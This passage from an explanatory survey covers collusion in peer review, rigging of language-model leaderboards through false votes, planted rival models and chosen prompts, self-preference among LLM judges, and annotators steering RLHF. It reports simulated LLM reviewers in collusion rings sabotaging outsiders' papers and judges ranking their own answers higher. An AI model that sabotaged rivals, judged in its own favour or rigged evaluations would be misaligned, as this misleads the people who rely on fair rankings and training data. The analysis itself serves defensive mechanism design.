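In a large pool such as ALMA's, one reviewer who marks down rivals gains little. Li and colleagues asked when size also protects a conference against collusion rings. They simulated conferences in which everybody writes and reviews papers, each paper gets four reviews, and the 27 per cent of papers with the highest scores are accepted. Colluders give their allies' papers the top score.

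Suppose that a paper's author has $m$ allies among the other $A-1$ people in the pool, and the organiser draws $R$ reviewers at random. Each place goes to an ally with probability $m/(A-1)$, so the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

$$E=\frac{Rm}{A-1}\approx\frac{Rm}{A}.$$

Li and colleagues call this the exposure index. The probability of getting at least one ally can't exceed the expected number of allies, and the probability of getting none is at most $\left(1-\frac{m}{A-1}\right)^R\le e^{-E}$. Therefore

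$$1-e^{-E}\;\le\;\Pr(\text{at least one ally})\;\le\;E.$$

In a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers, each author has 19 allies, which makes $E$ about 0.0076. A top score from an ally changed the decision on about 31 per cent of the papers that received one. The ring should therefore win about $0.0076\times0.31$, or 0.24 per cent, of its papers through collusion, and the simulation gave 0.243 per cent. Doubling the reviewer pool would halve this share.

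Bidding removes that protection. Suppose the organiser grants each ally's bid with probability $\pi$ before filling the remaining places at random. A paper can avoid its author's allies only if all $m$ bids fail, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one ally})\;\ge\;1-(1-\pi)^m.$$

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula, so growth can't push the probability below this floor. With 10,000 reviewers, rings won the following shares of their papers through collusion:

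| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

In the last case, an average of 5.7 bids would succeed for a paper with only four reviewer places, so allies often write all the reviews. About 27 per cent of papers get in without any help, so if a ring's papers are of average quality and collusion gets another 71 per cent of them in, nearly all are accepted.

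These results show that a 50 per cent cap can be weak against a ring. A single ally has at most an even chance of getting the paper, but if four allies each reach the cap independently, at least one of them gets it 94 per cent of the time. To keep this probability below 10 per cent for a ring of 20, the organiser would have to grant allies' bids less than 0.55 per cent of the time. Since the organiser doesn't know who the allies are, that cap would have to apply to everyone, and more than 700 people, few of them experts on the paper's subject, would have to share the chance of filling its four places. Likewise, in preference data, a large pool of annotators dilutes a small ring only if the ring's members can't choose which comparisons they label.

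### Collusion combined with sabotage

In the simulations, each 1 per cent of reviews that were dishonest changed 4.4 per cent of the list of accepted papers under collusion, but only 0.7 per cent under sabotage. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion left it almost unchanged, so an organiser who checked only that correlation would miss the collusion.

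A ring also makes sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer pushes a rival's paper out, and the freed place goes to one of 100 rejected papers at random. A reviewer who wrote one of those papers has a 1 per cent chance of benefiting, but if the reviewer belongs to a ring of five with one rejected paper each, the ring has a 5 per cent chance for the same risk of being caught.

Li and colleagues then let language models make the decisions. Fifty agents, ten of them in two rings of five, played ten rounds. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members took 75 per cent of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, while agents that weren't in a ring took 12 per cent. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30 and 13 per cent.

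Some of this follows from the instructions, which told ring members to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. When the instructions told them to count only their own papers, the gap shrank, but DeepSeek agents in rings still sabotaged 39 per cent of the time and Qwen agents 26 per cent, against 12 and 15 per cent for those outside. A numerical agent that calculated its own best choice showed no such gap. Li and colleagues attribute the remainder to language models' bias towards their own group. The models may also have taken the phrase "informal alliance" in the instructions as a hint about how members were supposed to behave. Tests with other wordings could help separate these explanations.

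A simulation can show what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, but not whether they do. Li and colleagues calibrated their model to public figures about NeurIPS and ICLR, such as how often a second committee reverses a decision. These figures don't show how many reviewers collude or how often their bids succeed, so the grant rates of 10 and 30 per cent are assumptions. The direction of an effect can also depend on how the simulated agents make decisions. Under the same submission rule, sabotage lowered the total value of the accepted papers with numerical agents but raised it by about 8 per cent with DeepSeek agents.

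### Pairs and small rings

Two other simulations from 2026 found much smaller effects on the conference as a whole. Zhou and colleagues had language models play 140 reviewers of 100 invented papers, with collusion rings of two or three. Collusion raised the share of targeted papers that had an ally among their reviewers from just under 30 per cent to between 72 and 77 per cent. On a ten-point scale, these allies scored the papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did. Even when half the authors colluded, the correlation between average scores and an independent assessment of quality fell only from 0.804 to 0.775.

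Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Two people who helped each other raised their papers' chance of acceptance from 25.0 to 28.2 per cent. When 5 per cent of reviewers colluded using the most effective strategy, 70 honest papers out of roughly 1,500 lost their places. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because the papers that replaced them were also close to the threshold.

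These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' 71 per cent, the share of papers won by one ring whose 20 members all bid on one another's work. In a pair, each author has only one ally, who can write at most one of the three reviews. Even the large ring would hardly change the conference as a whole, since it would gain about 14 of 2,700 places if everyone submitted one paper. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, about 63 per cent of colluders' targeted bids succeeded, twice the highest rate in the table above, but the rings were tiny.

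Xing and Brian also asked why strangers would keep such a deal. Once Ann has Bob's paper, writing a generous review takes effort and may get her caught, while her own paper's acceptance depends on Bob's review, not hers. She does better to review honestly, however much she wants her paper accepted. Bob can work this out too, so neither has a reason to make the deal if they will never interact again.

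Repetition changes this, because authors see their reviews and can refuse to help a partner who let them down. Let $g$ be the average value of a partner's help at each conference, $w$ the average cost of helping in return, and $\delta$ the weight that a colluder gives to the next conference, which is lower if the partnership may end. Keeping the deal is worth $(g-w)/(1-\delta)$, while cheating is worth $g$ once and nothing afterwards. The deal can last only if

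$$\frac{g-w}{1-\delta}\ge g, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \delta\ge\frac{w}{g}.$$

Language models may make such deals easier to sustain, because they reduce the work of writing a convincing review and so lower $w$.

The cap on assignment probabilities also makes it harder for colluders to tell whether a partner has cheated them. If Bob doesn't get Ann's paper, she can't tell whether he was unlucky or never bid. In the simulation, the cap reduced the chance that a bid succeeded from 67 to 31 per cent under the most effective strategy. A faithful partner would then miss out twice in a row 47 per cent of the time, instead of 11 per cent. If Ann drops partners after two misses, she will lose many faithful ones, but waiting longer makes it easier for partners to cheat her. This uncertainty deters only colluders who don't trust each other, so it probably does little against old friends.

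### Friends and enemies

People can also favour a friend without any agreement, as the entrepreneurs in Maharashtra did with relatives. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies a planner who wants to give a grant to someone needy. Everyone except the planner knows who is needy. People want the grant for themselves first, then for a friend, then for someone they are neutral about, and least of all for an enemy.

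If the planner knows who is neutral about whom, a truthful rule can always choose a needy person when there is one. Suppose Ann and Bob are friends, and Cai, Dee and Eli are neutral about everybody. A candidate has a chance only if every neutral rater calls them needy. If Bob passes this test, his chance is one divided by the number of candidates who pass, based only on reports from people who are neutral about Bob. In this calculation, the planner ignores what Ann says about Bob, and also what she says about Cai, since ruling Cai out would help Bob. If only Bob and Cai are needy, each gets the grant half the time.

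The rule works if every pair of candidates shares at least one rater who is neutral about both. If raters disagree, the candidates' chances of getting the grant may add up to less than one, so sometimes nobody gets it.

Bloch and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can always choose a needy person if the planner doesn't know the relationships. Even a planner who does know them can't rely on neutral raters who are open to a deal, because any record of friendships would show two strangers as neutral even if they had agreed to help each other.

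## Rankings of language models by voters and judges with a stake

The operator of a public leaderboard for language models often doesn't know who the raters are, as Bloch and colleagues' planner does, because anyone can vote. On the best-known leaderboard, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by their scores.

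Arena began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023. By October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Developers advertise their places in the ranking, and since September 2025 Arena has sold them detailed evaluations of their models. A developer's employee who votes on Arena is an interested annotator, and so is anyone a developer pays to vote.

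### Voting for one's own model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated how many dishonest votes it takes to change a model's rank. They added a simulated cheat's votes to about 1.7 million past votes from Arena and recalculated the ranking. The cheat recognised the favoured model's answers 95 per cent of the time, always voted for the answers it recognised, and otherwise abstained.

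In this simulation, the fifth-placed model needed 322 such votes to rise one place and 3,127 to reach the top. The model in 129th place needed 381 to climb four places. Any given model appears in only a small share of the comparisons, so the cheat has to enter far more prompts than the number of votes needed. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took about 206,000 prompts.

If Arena knew who worked for whom, it could bar developers from voting on their own models, much as reviewers may not review their own papers. This rule would not make the ranking impartial.

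### Eleven votes on other people's models

Suppose that voters compare each pair of three models 100 times, with these results:

| Wins of | against A | against B | against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| B | 50 | – | 80 | 130 |
| C | 30 | 20 | – | 50 |

Every pair of models meets equally often, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by total wins, and B comes first. A's owner may vote only on matches between B and C. If the owner votes for C in 11 matches that B should have won, B falls to 119 wins and A comes first with 120, although A's results have not changed.

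The lie changes B's record against C from 80–20 to 69–31. If B's true chance of beating C is 80 per cent, honest voters would produce a result this bad for B less than 1 per cent of the time. An operator who knew that chance would be suspicious, but the operator doesn't know it and is running the leaderboard to estimate it.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found the same effect in a larger simulation of 129 models, which also used about 1.7 million past votes. A cheat who cast 20,000 extra votes raised the favoured model by about four places on average when lying only in comparisons that included it, and by about ten when lying in every comparison. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared at all, which is the situation a developer would be in if barred from voting on its own model.

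These gains are for a cheat who knows which models wrote the answers. When half of the comparisons stayed anonymous, the gain from lying everywhere fell to between four and six places. Adding another 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by only about one place. But the favoured models started at about 92nd place on average, so these results are weaker evidence about the top of the table.

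A few votes can change which model ranks first if the leaders are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the leader in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by reversing three of them and, separately, by adding nine. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing two votes from the same data was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

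Such small numbers are mostly a sign that the two leaders were too close for the votes to separate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted how many changes it takes to put the lower model ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty. Across their datasets, this took on average 13 times as many changes as simply putting it first. Readers who treat scores within the statistical uncertainty as a tie are therefore harder to fool than readers who look only at which model ranks first.

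### Splitting the models into two groups

A partition mechanism looks like the natural remedy, since it keeps owners away from every comparison that could affect them. The manipulation studies propose other defences and don't test a partition, so the arguments for and against it here rely on arithmetic.

Suppose 20 developers each enter one model and do all the voting themselves. The operator splits the models into two groups of ten, and developers in one group vote only on pairs in the other. Each group contains 45 pairs, so voters can compare 90 of the 190 possible pairs. Nobody can vote on the other 100, because each contains one model from each group and so always includes a model from the voter's own group.

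Votes on pairs within each group don't show how the two groups compare. If every score in one group rises by the same amount, the Bradley–Terry model still makes the same predictions for these 90 pairs. The operator might therefore ask neutral voters to judge the 100 mixed pairs and then fit one model to all the votes.

A joint fit would restore the reason to lie. In the three-model example, if A is in one group and B and C are in the other, A's owner votes only on B against C, and neutral voters judge A against both. This is the case in which 11 false votes put A first. In a joint fit, A's score depends on the scores of B and C as well as on A's results against them, so A's owner can affect A's rank by voting on B against C.

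To keep the ranking impartial, the operator has to decide beforehand which places each group gets, as Xu and colleagues did for conference papers. But then, even if every vote is honest and correct, the best of the 20 models comes first only if it is in the group assigned first place. With a random split, the wrong model comes first half the time, which matters because many people look at a leaderboard just to see which model is first.

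The operator could use only neutral voters' votes to decide how to interleave the two groups. But an operator with enough good neutral voters to do this may not need the owners' votes at all.

None of this works on a site with anonymous voters, because the operator can't assign a voter to a group without knowing which model the voter wants to win. Requiring people to log in would show which votes come from the same account, but not who pays its owner. A partition would suit a closed panel better, such as a group of developers who agree to judge one another's models under their own names.

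### Extra models and chosen prompts

A developer can also rise in the ranking without anyone casting a false vote. Suppose someone enters a fourth model, D, in the example above. D loses to A by 75 to 25 but to B by only 60 to 40. A now has 195 wins to B's 190, so A comes first. Impartial voting rules don't prevent this, because they restrict what voters can achieve with their ballots, not who enters the competition.

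Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tried this on more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the rival whose presence helped it most and added ten copies of that rival. One model rose from 19th to fourth, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

They also tried choosing prompts that suit the favoured model. A voter who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian can write every prompt in Hungarian and then vote honestly. Adding such comparisons lifted one model, Reka Core, from 33rd to 18th place. These methods and false voting had the following effects:

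| Method | Largest gain, in places |
|---|---|
| False votes | 20 |
| Copies of a helpful rival | 15 |
| Chosen prompts | 15 |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 |

These results are for whichever model gained most. Combining copies with chosen prompts moved only nine models up by more than ten places. Models rose most easily when several others scored just above them, because a small improvement then moved them past the whole group.

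The experiments with votes and prompts added as many as 10,000 comparisons, about a tenth of the data, although 500 prompts were sometimes enough to change a rank. False votes making up less than 2 per cent of the total raised models by two or three places. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2 per cent of it would be about 100,000. Smaller rankings, such as those for code or search, are closer in size to the data Fleisig and colleagues used.

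Against copies, Fleisig and colleagues propose counting a model's wins for more if it does well overall. They rank the models by their head-to-head results and multiply the wins of the model in place $r$ by

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r},$$

where $\beta$ sets how far the rule departs from ordinary Bradley–Terry scoring. This cut the largest gain from copies from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the new weights mainly prevent spectacular jumps. Against chosen prompts, they suggest sorting prompts by language or subject and giving each category equal weight. An operator can do this for Hungarian, but may not notice a narrower speciality.

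### Defences and evidence of cheating

Arena already had some protection when Huang, Nasr and colleagues did their study. It blocked bots, limited how much one person could use the site and looked for suspicious voters. It was also adding log-in and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compare such measures by what they add to the cost of an attack. If an attacker needs $N$ actions and each account can make at most $m$ before it attracts attention, the cost is

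$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

Requiring users to log in makes each account more expensive. Limits on use lower $m$, so the attacker needs more accounts, and reCAPTCHA raises the cost of every action. The last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the models. Huang, Nasr and colleagues expect these measures to make cheating much more expensive, but not to stop an attacker who can afford to hire many real people.

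Suspicious voters are harder to detect when they are careful. The proposed test estimates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast a given voter's votes. A cheat can pass it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the favoured model is absent. The operator could publish slightly altered scores to expose voters who copy them, but the leaderboard would then be less accurate for honest readers.

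Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes instead. Even when they removed every win by a model with less than a 30 per cent chance of winning, a cheat who lied in every vote still raised their model six or seven places. Such a filter also removes honest upsets, which are the votes most likely to show that the current ranking is wrong.

Another approach is to limit how often users can vote. The data company Scale runs a leaderboard of voice models inside its own chat service, where users talk to models for everyday purposes. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service offers users a comparison on fewer than 5 per cent of their prompts. Casting 1,000 votes would therefore take more than 20,000 spoken requests on average.

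Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to publish its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the results. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and adjusts the scores to correct for some models appearing more often than others. This adjustment does not separate false votes from honest ones. The policy does not mention bots, log-in or vote fraud.

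Private testing on Arena was the subject of a public dispute in 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that developers could test many versions of a model in private and release only the one with the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. Arena still lets developers test several versions, but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after release.

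The reported gains from rigged votes all come from simulations, and none of the studies documents a developer rigging a live ranking. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena stated in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper that it was not aware of any attempts. This is only slightly reassuring, because the operator benefits from a clean reputation and a cheat who votes like everyone else most of the time would leave few traces. Arena has also become far more valuable since then, and a high rank on it presumably has too.

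### Models that rank one another

Leaderboards can also use language models as judges. This solves the problem of anonymous voters, since the organiser knows which model is judging, but it doesn't by itself make the rankings more robust. The Decoder reports that removing nine of 49,938 judgments by models changed the leader.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six models from 2024 rank one another. Three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three were Claude models from Anthropic. For each question, the procedure has three steps:

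1. Every model writes an answer.
2. Every model receives all six answers, without names and in random order, and ranks them from best to worst, including its own.
3. The organiser combines the six rankings by the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with those submitted.

If $\pi_i$ is the ranking from model $i$ and $d$ counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, the combined ranking is

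$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i} d(\pi, \pi_i).$$

Gao and colleagues compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same models. On a set of general questions, the median correlation was 0.57 for the combined ranking and at most 0.37 for any single judge. Combining judges clearly raised the correlation, but agreement with Arena shows only that the models' preferences are similar to those of Arena's voters.

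They also checked whether the models favoured their own answers. The table shows the average place that each model gave itself and the average place that the other five gave it, where 1 is best:

| Model | General: own view | General: peers' view | Maths: own view | Maths: peers' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November) | 2.52 | 2.93 | 2.08 | 2.74 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 4.15 | 4.34 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
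| GPT-4o (May) | 3.63 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.31 | 2.43 | 3.22 | 2.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.02 | 3.93 | 2.88 | 3.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.21 | 4.07 | 4.02 | 5.07 |

On general questions, all six models ranked themselves higher than their peers ranked them, by 0.43 places on average. Gao and colleagues describe this self-preference as consistent, but the maths results include two exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own maths answers two thirds of a place lower than the other models did, and the May version of GPT-4o also ranked its own slightly lower.

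#### Bias or strategy

Self-preference need not be strategic. Strategic misreporting would be sabotage, in which a model ranks a rival's answer below its own assessment of that answer. Nothing in this procedure rewards a model for finishing first, and Gao and colleagues say that they did not study strategic behaviour. A model may instead favour answers written in its own style. It may also repeat its own mistakes when judging, since a model that gets a sum wrong will probably mark other answers with the same wrong result as correct.

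Researchers could separate plain bias from strategic judging by changing the prize, as Balietti and colleagues did with human artists. They could tell the judges in some runs that the lowest-ranked model will be withdrawn, and in others that the ranking has no consequences. Plain bias should be about the same in both. Strategic judges would change their rankings when something was at stake, pushing down their closest rivals most. Language models can behave this way when their instructions give them a reason to, as Li and colleagues' simulated reviewers did.

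The two problems need different remedies. An impartial rule removes the reason to misreport but does not change a judge's taste. Leaving out the models' rankings of themselves removes the self-preference but still lets a model mark down its rivals. When Gao and colleagues left out these self-rankings on the general questions, the November version of GPT-4o fell from an average place of 2.40 to 2.71. No other model moved by more than 0.13, presumably because each model was only one judge among six.

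Leaving out self-rankings also doesn't remove favouritism towards related models. If the versions of GPT-4o favour their own style, they may favour one another's too. Gao and colleagues' figures can't show whether this happens, because the peer rankings are averaged across related and unrelated models. They could check by comparing the ranks each model received from its own developer's models with those it received from the other developer's.

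#### A rule that is harder to exploit

Without self-rankings, the Kemeny–Young method also offers some protection against strategic judges. When the majority results for all pairs of models form a single consistent order, the method returns that order. A model's place then depends only on how many others beat it, and its own ballot isn't counted in those comparisons. The model can improve its place only if the majority results include a tie or a cycle, or if its ballot can create one.

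If B beat A by 51 to 49 in the three-model example, instead of drawing, A's owner would need 13 false votes on B against C to put A first under Bradley–Terry scores, and 32 under the Kemeny–Young method. Those 32 votes would make C beat B by 52 to 48, creating a loop in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. The Kemeny–Young method breaks the loop by overriding its narrowest majority, B's win over A, so A comes first.

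The protection is weaker in a small group. With six models that don't rank themselves, only four judges compare any given pair, so 2–2 ties will be common and a strategic judge could exploit them.

Here the organiser can use a partition to remove the remaining opportunities. Putting each developer's models in the same group would also stop them from judging each other. The three versions of GPT-4o would rank the Claude models, and vice versa. Each judge would rank three answers instead of six, and Gao and colleagues found that lists this short hardly changed their results when the lists overlapped enough to connect all the models. But no judge would compare a GPT model with a Claude model, so the organiser would again have to decide in advance which group gets first place.

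## Annotators who want to steer the trained model

A leaderboard ranks finished language models, but people's choices between answers are also used to train them. A developer starts with a model that can already write passable answers. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts these choices by giving every answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model in many small steps so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the choices.

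An interested annotator may own an item being judged, for instance because her employer's model wrote one of the two answers. She is then both a candidate and a rater, and the developer can try to keep her away from comparisons that affect her item, as a partition does. Another annotator may be a voter but not a candidate, because he owns none of the items but wants the finished model to favour a political party or refuse fewer requests.

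An annotator who wants to steer the trained model isn't a candidate for selection, so every rule is impartial as far as he is concerned, even one he can easily manipulate. Extending impartiality to everything he cares about would mean discarding his labels. The developer instead needs a strategyproof rule, under which the annotator can influence the model but never gains by lying.

Developers sometimes want annotators to apply the developers' preferences instead of voting for their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT in 2022 as saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Because a label in such a project can be wrong, the developer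 can audit it. Auditing is much harder when the developer wants to know what the annotators themselves prefer.

### How one annotator can outweigh the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this second situation. Each of $k$ annotators labels $n$ comparisons that the developer has chosen in advance. A list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, describes answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and annotator $i$ values the answer at

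$$r_i(s,a)=\langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a)\rangle,$$

which is the sum of the features multiplied by that annotator's personal weights $\theta_i$. The developer wants the model with the highest welfare, meaning the average value across annotators. An annotator can lie by labelling as if their weights were different.

Suppose that answers differ only in whether they contain a joke. Four annotators each value a joke at +0.2, and a fifth, Max, values it at −0.5. The total is +0.3, so the model should joke. If Max makes his value look like −0.9, the total becomes −0.1 and the model stops joking.

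Max never gives a numerical rating, but the Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly he feels from how consistently he chooses. If his true score for the joke is −0.5, he would reject it in 62 per cent of comparisons. To make the model estimate −0.9, he has to reject it in 71 per cent, and that difference would be hard to recognise as a lie.

With more features, one annotator can do far more damage. In a simplified version of an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh, Jo, cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. The developer can train the model to give one of two kinds of answer:

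| | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Honest labels give A a total of 0.99 and B a total of 0.01. But if Jo labels as if only bullet points mattered, B appears to be worth 1 and wins. Jo gets a very slightly funnier model, but the annotators' combined welfare falls by 99 per cent.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each annotator's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' total welfare. They also show that annotators can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximise the welfare of the worst-off annotator, but don't calculate how much harm that could do.

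### The price of a strategyproof method

They then prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. With 100 annotators, that is 1 per cent. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the limit holds even if the developer can work out everyone's reported weights exactly.

The proof relies on a theorem about elections due to Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975). If a voting rule involves no chance, at least three candidates can win, and no voter can ever gain by lying, then one voter must be a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

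To apply it, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a possible answer. Each annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. Any strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule, so either it has a dictator or only two answers can win.

Suppose Ann is the dictator. She ranks answer 1 first and answer 2 second, while everybody else ranks answer 2 first and answer 1 last. The method picks answer 1, which is worth about 1 in total, although answer 2 is worth almost $k$. If instead the method can only pick one of two fixed answers, all the annotators may agree that only two other answers are good, and the method will still pick something worth almost nothing.

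A lottery doesn't seem to help. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery over candidates must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules under which only two candidates can win. Suppose each of $k$ annotators has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator picks an answer worth about 1, while the shared second choice is worth almost $k$. If many answers could be that second choice, the rules limited to two answers will rarely pick it.

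This part of the proof looks less secure. Gibbard's theorem requires that voters can't gain by lying, however strongly they prefer one candidate to the next, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for only one pattern of preference strengths.

### Taking the median

The limit of $1/k$ allows for every possible conflict between annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues get much better results by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, so that more humour never has to mean less accuracy. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable):

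1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's own labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the annotator reported.
3. Pick one point from every region and take the median for each feature separately. Collect the medians that all possible picks would produce.
4. Score each model the developer could train by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
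5. Choose the model with the highest score.

With unlimited data, each region shrinks to a point. The method then turns a feature fully up if its median weight is positive and fully down if it is negative. In the joke example, the median is +0.2 whether Max reports −0.5, −0.9 or −100. His weight is already below the median, so reporting a lower one changes nothing, and reporting one above the median could only help the people who like jokes.

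The median loses this property when the model has to trade one feature against another. Suppose that three annotators value two answers as follows, and the model can give only one of them:

| | Ann | Bob | Cai | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

B has the higher median. If Ann pretends that B is worthless to her, its median falls to 0.1 and A, which she prefers, wins. Real models involve many such trade-offs. For example, an answer can't be both brief and exhaustive.

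Where the assumption does hold, the first guarantee limits what an annotator can gain by lying. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The gain isn't always zero, because errors in the estimates can push a median across zero and an annotator may profit by correcting for that. Four times as many labels halve the limit. The number $\kappa_i$ is large when annotator $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some kinds of behaviour. They have to cover everything the model could be trained to do, because a liar might steer it anywhere.

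The second guarantee limits how far welfare falls short of the best possible, if annotators are honest or follow any strategy that is at least as good as every other whatever their colleagues do:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \kappa_i^*.$$

Here $\kappa_i^*$ measures only how well the comparisons cover the behaviour of the best model. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from estimation errors. Increasing the number of annotators tenfold cuts the first term to about a third. But to stop the second from growing, each annotator would have to label about 100 times as many comparisons, so the developer would need about 1,000 times as many labels in all.

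### When a minority cares strongly

Now suppose Max really does value jokes at −0.9. The total is −0.1, so the best model would not joke, but the median is still +0.2. The median would be the same even if a joke about some tragedy hurt him so much that he valued it at −5. Exaggeration doesn't affect the median only because the median doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

This also exposes a gap in the second guarantee. In their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median as approaching the average as the number of annotators grows, provided that the annotators' weights come independently from a distribution without too many extreme values. This is true of symmetrical distributions but not of lopsided ones. With 5,000 annotators in the same proportions as Max and his four colleagues, the median is still +0.2 and the average still −0.02. The first term then understates the loss,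 which hiring more annotators doesn't remove.

Other strategyproof rules have the same weakness. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and uses the model that person would like best. They show that a single model can usually reproduce this random choice by varying its answers. Nobody gains by lying, but the rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most mildly prefer the opposite.

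They then looked for this pattern in four sets of real choices, including those of 2,387 annotators who compared answers from language models. They didn't find it, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. But they inferred strength of feeling from the choices, so someone who cares deeply but chooses inconsistently would appear not to care much.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find an idealised case in which ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is already strategyproof. The case assumes that honest annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and that the trained model later chooses between the same pairs of answers. Each annotator is then as well off, on average, as if the model settled every choice by following a randomly drawn annotator. Lying about a comparison therefore only makes the model more likely to choose the answer the annotator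 likes less.

This protection disappears if the developer pushes the model towards whichever answer scores highest. Scores based on pooled labels follow the Borda count, so annotators can again gain by misreporting comparisons between rivals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels.

### Charging for influence

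In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, that share one model. Each group reports its size and its own reward model. The method still sums the groups' rewards, but it charges a group for changing the result. Without payments, a group usually gains by exaggerating, for instance by pretending to dislike its least favourite answers more than it does.

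Their payment follows the VCG auctions mentioned earlier. If $W_{-i}$ is the welfare of everyone except group $i$, less the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then group $i$ pays

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i)-W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i).$$

Each group therefore pays for the harm it does to the others. In the joke example, counting a model without jokes as worth nothing to anyone and ignoring the penalty, Max faces these results:

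| Max's true value | His report | Jokes? | He pays | His result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.9 | No | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | No | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| −0.9 | −0.5 | Yes | 0 | −0.9 |

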